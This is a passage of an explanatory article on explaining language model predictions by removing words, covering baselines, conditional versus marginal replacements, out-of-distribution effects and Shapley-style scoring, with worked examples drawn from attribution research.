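# Explaining language model predictions by removing words: baselines, contrasts and conflicting attributions

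## What does it mean to explain a prediction by removing words?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. They write an answer by repeatedly predicting one small piece of text and adding it to what they have already read. Anyone can see the text that goes in and comes out, but it is much harder to see why a particular input led to a particular output, because a single prediction can involve billions of numbers inside the model.

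Feature attribution is one family of techniques for explaining a model's prediction. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as one that assigns each input word a relevance score reflecting its contribution to the prediction. Removal-based methods get these scores by taking a word out, running the model again and measuring the change.

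### From tokens to probabilities

The small pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation for GPT-like models. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these lists in turn, and in each layer the list at a given position can take in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by a matrix to produce one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, the model's raw score for that token as the next one.

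Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, then

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these percentages exactly as they were, because only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. A token that leads another by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two logits are.

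### Taking one word away

Suppose a model is given "The film was not bad. I" and assigns the continuation "liked" a logit of 1. If removing "not" leaves "The film was bad. I" and lowers the logit of "liked" to −2, then "not" contributes 1 − (−2) = 3 to the score of "liked". (The numbers are invented.) A positive contribution means that the word raised the score, a negative one that it lowered the score, and zero that removing the word made no difference.

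Repeating this for every token, and putting each one back before removing the next, gives a score for each token. This method is called leave-one-out, though some papers call it occlusion or erasure. The scores explain only the model's output for "liked" in this sentence. The 3 measures the influence of "not" on that output, and "not" might get a quite different score for "hated", or for "liked" after some other sentence.

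Even this small subtraction involves three decisions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that the same three are enough to specify 26 existing explanation methods, including many that had looked unrelated: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the effects. (A feature is any part of the input that can get its own score. Here it is a token.)

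**How to remove a feature.** Most models need a complete input to produce any output, so *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that removing a feature takes more than denying the model access to it. The method must either fill the gap or close it up. Some methods insert a fixed value, such as zero. Others average the model's output over many values that the missing feature might have had. Covert and colleagues count a feature as properly removed only if the result no longer depends on what the feature was. Some popular techniques fail this condition. Blurring part of a photograph, for instance, does not remove something as large as a mountain.

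**Which behaviour to examine.** The film example used a logit, but a method could use the probability instead, and the numbers would change. Suppose the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 20, both with and without "not". Then removing "not" cuts the probability of "liked" from about 12% to 0.7%. For this same pair of runs, the contribution of "not" is 3 if the score is the logit, 0.11 if it is the probability, and 2.88 if it is the natural logarithm of the probability.

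A method can also score words by their effect on the model's error. If the text actually continued with "hated", a word that makes "liked" more probable may well make the prediction worse, and would then get a negative score. Other methods measure the average error over a whole dataset, which shows what the model relies on in general but cannot explain a single prediction.

**How to summarise the effects.** Together, the removal rule and the chosen behaviour define a value function, $v(S)$: the model's score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. If each word and the full stop is one token, then "The film was not bad. I" has seven tokens, and there are 2⁷ = 128 sets to choose from, each with its own value. For a prompt of 100 tokens the number of sets has 31 digits. Nobody could read such a table, let alone compute it, so the method has to boil it down. Leave-one-out does so by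 giving token $i$ the score

$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

where $D$ is the full set of tokens and $D \setminus \{i\}$ is the full set without $i$. For the film sentence this takes only eight of the 128 values. One could just as well go the other way, start from an empty input, add a single token and record the gain. The two procedures need not agree, since a word may matter a great deal in company and hardly at all alone. There are also methods that give no scores and instead pick out a small set of tokens that can sustain the prediction without the rest.

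Two well-known methods illustrate these choices. Occlusion, in its original form for images, removes features one at a time by setting each to zero, and measures the effect on the model's prediction for a single input. SHAP also explains the prediction for a single input, but it makes the other two choices differently. It removes a feature by averaging the prediction over the values the feature could plausibly have taken given the remaining features, and it summarises the effects with the Shapley value, an average over every order in which the features could be added. In the film sentence, Occlusion would set the numbers that represent "not" to zero and record the fall in the score. SHAP would average the score over the words that could plausibly have stood between "was" and "bad", and would repeat the comparison with other words missing too.

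The three choices are independent, so one can change any of them and keep the others fixed. PredDiff, for example, matches Occlusion except that it averages over replacement values where Occlusion inserts zeros. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues mixed the options freely and produced more than 60 new methods. When two methods give different scores for the same word, one can check which choices they do not share and change those one by one to see where the difference comes from.

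The framework predates today's chatbots, but it fits methods that researchers now use on them. One of the methods tested in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes a sentence by overwriting it with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. The behaviour it examines is the log-probability of the tokens the model generated, and the summary is how much that log-probability drops when each sentence is removed on its own. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares attribution methods on six language models, describes occlusion in much the same way, but with single tokens or short spans instead of sentences.

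### Causes by subtraction

Covert and colleagues suggest that so many researchers arrived at the same idea because it reflects how people ordinarily reason about causes. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of difference. If an effect occurs in one situation but not in another, and the two situations differ in only one respect, then that difference is the cause of the effect or an indispensable part of the cause. Psychologists call the same move a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines an event without one of its circumstances and considers whether it would still have happened. For example, when a driver crashes on an unusual route home, people ask what would have happened on the usual one.

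Leave-one-out applies this method to a model. The two situations are two runs, the circumstance is a word, and the effect is the score. In one way a model suits the method better than a car crash does, because we can run the second situation instead of having to imagine it.

The analogy also shows where removal can go wrong. Mill's conclusion holds only if the two situations are alike in every other respect, and deleting a word rarely changes only one thing. Without "not", the film sentence is still good English, but it is one token shorter and every later token has moved up a place. Deleting "film" makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a fall in the score might come from the missing word or from the damage to the sentence, and a single subtraction cannot separate the two. Mill's phrase "an indispensable part of the cause" also allows for other parts, so the 3 for "not" does not mean that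 "not" would have produced the effect without the rest of the sentence.

Removal is also limited to finding causes of the model's output, which Covert and colleagues distinguish from causes of the outcome in the world. Suppose a model predicts illness from medical records and relies heavily on the patient's postcode. Removing the postcode would change the prediction, so a high score for it would be a correct finding about the model, but it would not show that postcodes make people ill.

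Another kind of counterfactual explanation looks for a small edit to the input that changes the output, such as a change to a loan application that would have got it approved. Covert and colleagues consider such edits informative but note that it takes many of them to show how much each feature matters. Removal-based explanations summarize the effects of many removals in one list of scores.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) divides many existing attribution methods into removal-based and gradient-based ones. Removal-based methods compare the model's score with and without a token's information, whereas gradient-based methods calculate how sensitive the score is to an infinitesimal change in the numbers that represent the token.

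### Faithful or merely convincing

People usually encounter attributions as heat maps, which show the input text with high-scoring words in darker colours. If "not" and "bad" are dark and everything else is pale, the picture makes immediate sense, but it may not be true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A list of word scores is faithful if the scores describe what the prediction depends on.

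An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system would soon do better at their task, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. They might come to trust the highlights too. Yet the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So a study that finds explanations help people does not show that they are faithful.

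People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. A reader can judge only whether the highlighted words are the ones he or she would have relied on. Suppose that the model in the film example had learned to predict "liked" after almost any short sentence about a film, and paid little attention to "not" or "bad". A heat map with those two words in dark colours would still look right to nearly everyone, and the faithful map, with "film" dark and "not" pale, would look wrong. The same objection applies to grading a method by its agreement with words that human annotators have marked. Such grading also makes mistakes hard to explain, because a model that goes wrong may have done so by ignoring the very words that annotators would mark.

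The difference matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to question it.

Removal has an advantage in faithfulness because its scores come from the model's actual outputs, not from anyone's idea of a good reason. If the logit of "liked" fell from 1 to −2, for example, the drop of 3 is a direct measurement. Inferring what the prediction depends on from a handful of such measurements is more doubtful. Lin and colleagues also point out that, under any given removal rule, two models with identical outputs on every possible input must get identical removal-based scores, even if they compute those outputs differently. Some researchers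 count this as a virtue, but it means that removal can be faithful to what a model's output depends on without showing how the model works inside.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition. A critic who searches long enough can nearly always find an input on which a method fails. They would therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or even a particular kind of input.

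## What can stand in for a removed word?

Suppose a model reads the review "Not bad" and gives "Recommended" a logit of 1 as the next token. Replacing "bad" with a mask, a special token that marks a gap, brings the logit down to −0.5. The word "good" brings it down to −1.5, because "Not good" is a complaint. "Terrible" leaves it at 0.8, because "Not terrible" is nearly as kind as "Not bad". So the contribution of "bad" is 1.5, 2.5 or 0.2. (The numbers here and in the other "Not bad" calculations serve only as illustration.)

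All three subtractions are correct, but they give different answers because each compares "bad" with a different baseline. The word matters a lot if the alternative is "good" and hardly at all if it is "terrible". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people often present attributions without mentioning the alternative, even though a word can only be important in comparison with some input that lacks it.

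### The replacements and the questions behind them

Most of the removals that researchers use on text fall into six groups.

| Removal | What happens to the text | Positions of later tokens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The word goes and the gap closes | Move up | What if the writer had left this word out? |
| Special token (unknown, mask, padding or end-of-sequence) | A marker takes the word's place | Stay the same | What if this marker stood here? |
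| Zero embedding | Zeros replace the numbers that represent the word | Stay the same | What if these numbers were all zero? |
| Blocked attention | The word stays, but other positions cannot use it | Stay the same | What if the rest of the model had no access to this word? |
| Hand-picked word | One real word replaces another | Stay the same if both words have equally many tokens | What if the writer had chosen that word? |
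| Sampled words | Many versions, each with a different likely word | Stay the same if the words have equally many tokens | What if we knew only the surrounding words? |

Replacing a word with a special token keeps the other words in place, but none of these tokens is neutral. An unknown token stands for a word missing from the vocabulary. Padding tokens extend shorter texts so that a computer can process texts of different lengths together. An end-of-sequence token in the middle of a prompt may make the rest look like the start of a new document. Mask tokens come from models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in hidden words. How a model responds to any of these tokens depends on where they appeared in its training data, if they appeared at all.

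A model's layers process a zero embedding, which is a list of zeros, like any other list, even though it looks emptier. Normally, no token in the vocabulary has this embedding. "Zero" is also ambiguous in this literature. Hase and colleagues use it for a list of zeros, but in the experiments in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), it means token number zero in the vocabulary, which is the padding token.

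Hase and colleagues proposed blocking attention, the step in which one position takes in information from others. Blocking attention to a single token leaves it in the input but stops other positions from using it. In a GPT-like model, this does not remove the influence of the prompt's last token, because the prediction comes from that token's own position.

Replacing a word with a hand-picked one tests for one clear, specific difference, such as the effect of changing "he" to "she" in a job application. Sometimes that is exactly what someone wants to know. But whoever picks the word strongly influences the score, as in the example with "good" and "terrible".

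Sampling avoids the choice of a single word by averaging over many. A second language model looks at the gap after "Not" and gives each word a probability of filling it. Say the probabilities are 50% for "good", 40% for "bad" and 10% for "terrible". The average logit is then

$$0.5 \times (-1.5) + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = -0.27$$

and the contribution of "bad" is 1 − (−0.27) = 1.27. Notice that "bad" itself comes back 40% of the time, and each time it does, the difference is zero. A word that its context makes almost certain will therefore get a score near zero, however much the model relies on it.

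### Three value functions

So far only one word has gone missing at a time. Methods that remove several at once have to deal with all the gaps together, and how they do so shapes the value function $v(S)$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, set out three versions. Let $f$ be the score, $x$ the actual input, $S$ the set of tokens that stay and $\bar{S}$ the set of missing ones. With a fixed baseline $x'$, such as a row of masks or some other text, the value function is

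$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$$

The other two use random replacements $X_{\bar{S}}$ and take the average score, written $\mathbb{E}$. The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

where the replacements come from text in general, without regard to the words that stay. The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

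where the replacements come only from texts that contain the words that stay, in the same places. Special tokens, zero embeddings and hand-picked words are all fixed baselines. Deletion and blocked attention fit none of the three formulas, because they put nothing in the gap.

The two averages fill the gap after "Not" differently. A marginal draw picks a word by its overall frequency, so it often produces combinations such as "Not film" and "Not of". A conditional draw picks only words that follow "Not". When several words are missing, the marginal rule draws them together, so they fit one another but may clash with the remaining words.

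The marginal rule is also called "interventional", because it treats the remaining words as values that someone has set by hand. The conditional rule is also called "observational". The choice between them has a large effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in attribution with Shapley values, and notes that Sundararajan and Najmi found four different quantities all called Shapley values.

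### Should a replacement fit the words around it?

Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional rule is wrong in principle, even though it seems natural to replace a missing word with something that makes sense in the sentence. They reason that a model's inputs are the causes of its output, regardless of how the corresponding things in the world are related. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and leave the others alone. Under the conditional rule, fixing one input also changes what we assume about the others, so its effect gets mixed up with theirs.

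They show this with a model that has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. In the data the two are always equal, and each value is equally common. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1, while the average output is 0.5. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Under the conditional rule, adding the second input first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it reveals the value of the first. Adding it last changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.25, although the model never uses it. Under the marginal rule, the second input gets 0 and the first gets the whole 0.5.

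Leave-one-out has the opposite problem. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" occur only together in some collection of texts, and the model's score depends on "Kong" alone. If we remove "Kong" and draw a word that fits after "Hong", we get "Kong" back every time, so leave-one-out gives it a contribution of zero. The conditional rule can therefore credit a word that the model ignores or deny credit to a word on which the score depends, depending on how the method summarises the removals.

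The theory behind SHAP used the conditional average, but the software approximated it with the marginal average because that is easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues considered this a mistake because they thought the marginal average was the right quantity to compute.

The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports that Frye and colleagues called these "impossible data points". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises a similar objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who expected strongly correlated features to get implausibly large scores in risk-management models. Another argument for conditioning is that, if $f$ is a probability that the model estimates correctly, the conditional average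 is the probability one should assign on seeing only the remaining words. This makes it a natural measure of how much information a word adds.

Covert and colleagues require that the result not depend on what the removed feature was, but both averages meet this requirement, so it doesn't settle the choice between them. Researchers also disagree about whether it is a fault to credit an unused feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate in which Adler and colleagues wanted methods to detect indirect influence, while Merrick and Taly found it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the function.

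Chen and colleagues think that one camp wants scores that are true to the model, the other wants scores that are true to the data, and each needs its own rule. In their first example, they used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional scores assigned body mass index no importance. The observational scores assigned it some, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. For anyone who wants to know how the model works, assigning importance to an unused feature is an error. But if the missing feature were ethnicity, for example, observational scores could reveal that the model was using other features as a substitute for it.

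They then set up one test for each purpose. For the first they trained a model on data from a lending site to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, went down each ranking and set up to ten features to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was close to inevitable, however. In a linear model the interventional score of feature $i$ is

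$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how far the model's output moves when someone sets the feature to its average, so the test measured the very thing that the scores record.

The second test used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, added up their values with some noise, and treated the sum as each patient's response to a drug. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. The interventional scores did about as well when they were applied to a model that itself spreads credit across correlated genes. Fitting that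 model took seconds, while the calculation behind the observational scores took six hours.

People who ask why a chatbot gave an answer usually want to know about the model, like the loan applicant. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanation work, which favours the interventional rule. But this rule has its worst side effects in language, because words depend so strongly on their neighbours that random replacements mostly produce nonsense. Chen and colleagues note that the two rules agree when features are independent, but that is little help with sentences.

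### Inputs unlike anything in training

A sentence with random words in it is out-of-distribution, and a sentence with a gap or a special token often is too. As with the deletion of "film" earlier, the model's prediction may change because the input is unusual as well as because the word is missing.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describe a hypothetical sentiment classifier (a model that labels text as positive or negative) that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word turns the label negative, so almost every word seems important. In a negative review, the same deletions change nothing, so no word seems important. In both cases, the scores would measure only how the model responds to ungrammatical text.

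Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. When a padding token replaced the second comma, the probability dropped to 0.890, although a comma should hardly affect whether a review is positive. Replacing the comma with "a" left the probability at 0.977, so the padding token itself seems to account for most of the drop.

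Hase and colleagues question the usual view, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues, that we cannot tell whether a strange input or missing information caused the drop. They argue that for one particular trained model there is no ambiguity, because replacing the word changed the prediction. They add that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

They object to where the model's reaction comes from. People who look at word scores expect to learn how the model came to treat certain words as evidence, which should depend on its training data. But the data contain no guidance for kinds of input that never occur in them. The model's reaction to such inputs depends largely on its prior, meaning the tendencies built into its design and training settings, and on the random numbers its training started from.

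Hase and colleagues give the example of training BERT to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. Removing a word means replacing it with a mask. Each input is only one word long, so removal always leaves a single mask, and every score is the model's output for the word minus its output for that mask. The dictionary contains no masks, so the model has never learned what to output for one. Retraining from a different random start could change that output, which would shift every score. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

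I think both accounts are needed in practice.

Random starts explain why a score can be unreliable even though the subtraction behind it is exact. The older worry about strange inputs still applies if we take a large drop as a sign that a word carried a lot of meaning.

### Filling the gap with likely words

One remedy is to make sure that the model only ever reads plausible text. Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method in 2020. Both let BERT propose words for the gap and average the classifier's output over the proposals. In the notation of Harbecke and Alt, the contribution of word $x_i$ to class $c$ is

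$$r(x_i) = f_c(x) - \sum_{\hat{x}_i} p_{LM}(\hat{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_c(x_{\setminus i}, \hat{x}_i)$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without the word, $\hat{x}_i$ is a candidate replacement and $p_{LM}$ is the probability that the language model gives it. This is the conditional value function with one word missing. Kim and colleagues use the same average, but they measure the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) where Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities.

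One of Harbecke and Alt's examples is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labelled as negative. Of the methods they compared, only those based on resampling gave "forced" a high score. They did so because some replacements reversed the prediction. With "cold" or "old" in place of "forced", the classifier was certain that the review was negative, but with "warm", the probability of a negative label fell to 0.0007, and "beautiful" and "sweet" had much the same effect. A single positive adjective at the start could therefore outweigh "thoroughly condescending", which deleting "forced" did not reveal.

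Harbecke and Alt also calculated the correlation between different methods' whole lists of scores on three tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Task | Resampling and deletion | Resampling and unknown token |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.52 | 0.47 |
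| Is a sentence grammatical? | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The agreement is lowest for grammar, which makes sense because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, while BERT's replacements tend to keep it grammatical. The two removals therefore push the classifier in opposite directions. The correlations show how much the explanations depend on the replacement, but not which replacement is better. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

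Kim and colleagues tried to show that BERT's replacements work better than padding tokens. On film reviews with sentiment labels for individual words, neutral words got an average score of 0.053 with BERT's replacements and 0.175 with padding. Of the words labelled positive, 72% were among the ten highest-scoring words in their sentence with BERT's replacements, compared with 64% with padding. Both results fit the idea that padding gives some words undue credit. The evidence is limited, though, because agreement with human labels suggests that an explanation is plausible but does not establish that it is faithful to the model. Their method also did slightly better in a deletion test, but the test itself used BERT's replacements.

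The scores depend heavily on how the replacement words are chosen. Kim and colleagues tried four sources: all words with equal probability, words in proportion to their frequency in the training data, BERT, and BERT after further training on film reviews. Equal probabilities did not give sensible scores, and word frequencies, which correspond to the marginal rule, did only slightly better. Ordinary BERT picked out important words but also gave "film" a score of 0.256 and "movie" 0.631. After the further training, these scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

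The score for "film" shrank because of a change in the language model that proposed the replacements, while the classifier stayed the same. A language model trained on many film reviews predicts "film" more often, so the word returns more often and its score shrinks. Part of a resampling score therefore describes the language model. The lower score looks like progress, since "film" doesn't indicate whether a review is good, but a defender of the interventional rule would say that "film" was too rarely replaced with a different word for its effect to be measured well.

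Resampling also takes a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and an exact average would need one run of the classifier for each. Kim and colleagues left out candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which cut the average number of runs to 791 per word and hardly changed the scores. Two missing words with 791 candidates each have about 626,000 combinations, so longer gaps require a random sample. The proposed replacements also get worse as more of the sentence is removed. Harbecke and Alt add that the sentences a language model produces are not always fluent, and that even a fluent one can make no sense for the task.

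### Five removals compared

Hase and colleagues measured how much five ways of removing tokens disturb a model: blocking attention, substituting mask tokens, deleting the tokens, zeroing their embeddings, and averaging over replacements from a language model. They trained classifiers based on BERT and on RoBERTa, a close relative, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, with ten random starts for each combination. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the classifiers' accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method.

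Blocked attention and mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. On sentence pairs, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Language-model replacements, which should produce the most natural text, were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

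This last result may understate how well resampling works, because accuracy is a doubtful measure of it. If half of a positive review is missing, a language model can easily complete it as a fluent negative review. A classifier that then answers "negative" has classified the new text correctly, but the experiment counts the answer as an error. Masks and blocked attention add no new content, so a loss of accuracy is a fairer sign of disturbance for them. The experiment still shows that resampling is much better suited to removing a few words than to removing most of a text.

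Masks probably did well partly because BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on a great many of them before they were fine-tuned as classifiers. Kim and colleagues had left masks out of their comparison, reasoning that a mask must be out-of-distribution for a classifier because it never appears in the classifier's own training.

The remedy that Hase and colleagues propose takes this idea further. They change the training so that inputs with missing words become normal. For every text in a training batch they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random, with the same correct label. They call this counterfactual training. It cost 0.7 points of accuracy on complete texts, averaged over six datasets. In return, accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. The largest that they still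 report was 2.2 points, between blocked attention and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens gone. (They did not train with language-model replacements, which would have been too expensive.)

The choice of removal method therefore matters much less if the model has been trained on inputs with words removed in the same way. However, the explanation then applies to the retrained model. This may suit a company that can retrain its classifier before putting it to use, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a decision that an existing model has already made. Hase and colleagues also cannot guarantee that their training removes every influence of the random initialization.

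### Models that know what a mask is

Some recent language models get this kind of practice as part of their ordinary training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The training procedure for such models picks a noise level between 0 and 1, replaces each token by a mask with that probability, and has the model predict the original tokens. The model therefore sees some texts with a few masks, some with many, and some with only masks.

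Madsen and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a representation of "no information at this position", which makes masked inputs in-distribution by construction. This is a good argument as far as familiarity goes, because masking a word to explain a prediction gives the model the same kind of input as in training. The model also seems reasonably capable. Its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train.

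Even a mask the model has seen in training is not neutral in every sense. If training goes well, a model that learns to predict hidden tokens from visible ones will give the right probabilities given only the visible tokens. This provides the conditional value function without a second model or hundreds of runs, but it also has the conditional rule's weakness. If "Hong" is visible and "Kong" is masked, a well-trained model will behave much as if "Kong" were there, so masking will make the word look unimportant. The same is true of counterfactual training. Both remedies deal with strange inputs by adopting the conditional rule, so they will not satisfy someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues in the dispute over conditioning.

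Ordinary autoregressive models learn to predict the next token from the complete text before it, so they get no such training. Many have no mask token, so researchers have to use an end-of-sequence or padding token instead, or a spare vocabulary entry that rarely or never appeared in training. An end-of-sequence token has a meaning of its own. A spare token's embedding may still be close to its random initial values, which is the situation that worries Hase and colleagues.

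Masking is still common with these models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open language models by masking every possible combination of words in multiple-choice questions. One example has nine words in the question and four in the answer options, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 masked versions. They divide the model's score into its value when every word is masked and a separate effect for each combination of words. They prove that these parts add up exactly to the model's score on every masked version.

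This exact match would hold for any replacement, because there is one adjustable number for each masked version. Replacing every missing word with "banana" would give an equally perfect match, with completely different effects. The proof therefore shows that the division is complete for a given mask, but it doesn't establish that the mask is neutral.

The comparison by Hase and colleagues is a better test of neutrality. If all five removals had only taken information away, the classifiers should have been about equally accurate with each. Even excluding the language-model replacements, accuracy differed by up to 10 points, so not all of the removals can have been neutral. Those classifiers had also been exposed to masks in their early training, an advantage that an autoregressive model lacks. The effect may differ in size in a chatbot, but there is no good reason to assume that it is zero.

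Anyone with access to a model can check whether the choice of replacement affects the results for a particular prompt. One way is to mask something that should not matter, such as a comma, and see whether the score changes. Another is to repeat the calculation with a different special token, with deletion and with a few plausible words. If "not" scores highest every time, its importance probably does not depend on the replacement. If it scores highest only when an end-of-sequence token replaces it, the score may reflect the effect of adding that token more than the effect of removing "not".

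## How do many removals become one score per word?

Once a method has settled on a replacement, such as a mask, the review "Not bad" has just four versions. Suppose the model gives "Recommended" these logits:

| Words present | What the model reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mask, mask | 0 |
| "bad" | Mask, "bad" | −2 |
| "not" | "Not", mask | −0.5 |
| Both | "Not bad" | 1 |

As before, masking "bad" in the full review gives it a leave-one-out score of +1.5. Adding "bad" to an empty review lowers the model's score from 0 to −2, an effect of −2. Both calculations are correct. They differ because "bad" is part of mild praise when it follows "not" but is a complaint on its own.

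With two words, the Shapley value averages over two orders. "Bad" adds 1.5 if it comes after "not" and −2 if it comes first, so its average is −0.25. "Not" adds −0.5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after "bad", so its average is 1.25.

| | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Added alone | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

Depending on the scoring method, the same four outputs make "bad" look helpful, very harmful or slightly harmful. Only the Shapley values add up to 1, which is how much the whole review raised the score.

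### One formula with different weights

For longer texts, it helps to write these scores as versions of one formula. Let $D$ be the full set of $n$ tokens, and let the gain from adding token $i$ to a set $S$ be

$$g_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The score of token $i$ is then a weighted average of its gains,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D,\ i \notin S} p_{|S|}\; g_i(S)$$

taken over every set $S$ that lacks the token. The weight $p_{|S|}$ depends only on how many tokens are already there, and the weights of all the sets add up to 1. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, call scores of this form probabilistic values.

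| Score | Weight of a set with $k$ tokens | What it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $k = n-1$, otherwise 0 | Only the gain from completing the text |
| Added alone | 1 if $k = 0$, otherwise 0 | Only the gain over an empty text |
| Shapley value | $\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$ | The gains in all orders, so that every set size counts equally |
| Banzhaf value | $\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$ | The gains over all sets, so that every set counts equally |

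For two words, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, but for long texts the two can differ a lot. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the Shapley value gives 1% of the weight to each set size from 0 to 99. The Banzhaf value gives about 95% of the weight to sets of 40 to 59 tokens, because most sets are about that size. It therefore mainly measures a word's effect when about half of the text is missing, and a model's response to such fragments can depend heavily on what replaces the missing words. Leave-one-out has the advantage of using only nearly complete texts.

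The averages have the advantage of diluting errors in individual outputs. Lin and colleagues calculated how much each formula can magnify a change in the table of model outputs when converting it to scores, measuring both changes as the square root of a sum of squares. For ten tokens, their formulas give a maximum factor of about 3.3 for leave-one-out, 0.45 for Shapley and 0.06 for Banzhaf. Leave-one-out uses only eleven outputs, so an error in one of them changes a score by its full amount, whereas the Banzhaf value spreads its weight over all 1,024 outputs. Averaging protects only against scattered errors. If every output can be off by the same amount in the direction that most distorts a given score, that score can be off by twice that amount under all three methods.

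Suppose two three-word texts each raise a score from 0 to 6. In "great, superb, wonderful", any one word is enough to add all 6 points. In "kicked the bucket", the model adds 6 points to the score for "died" only if all three words are present.

| Score of each word | Any one word suffices | All three words needed |
|---|---|---|
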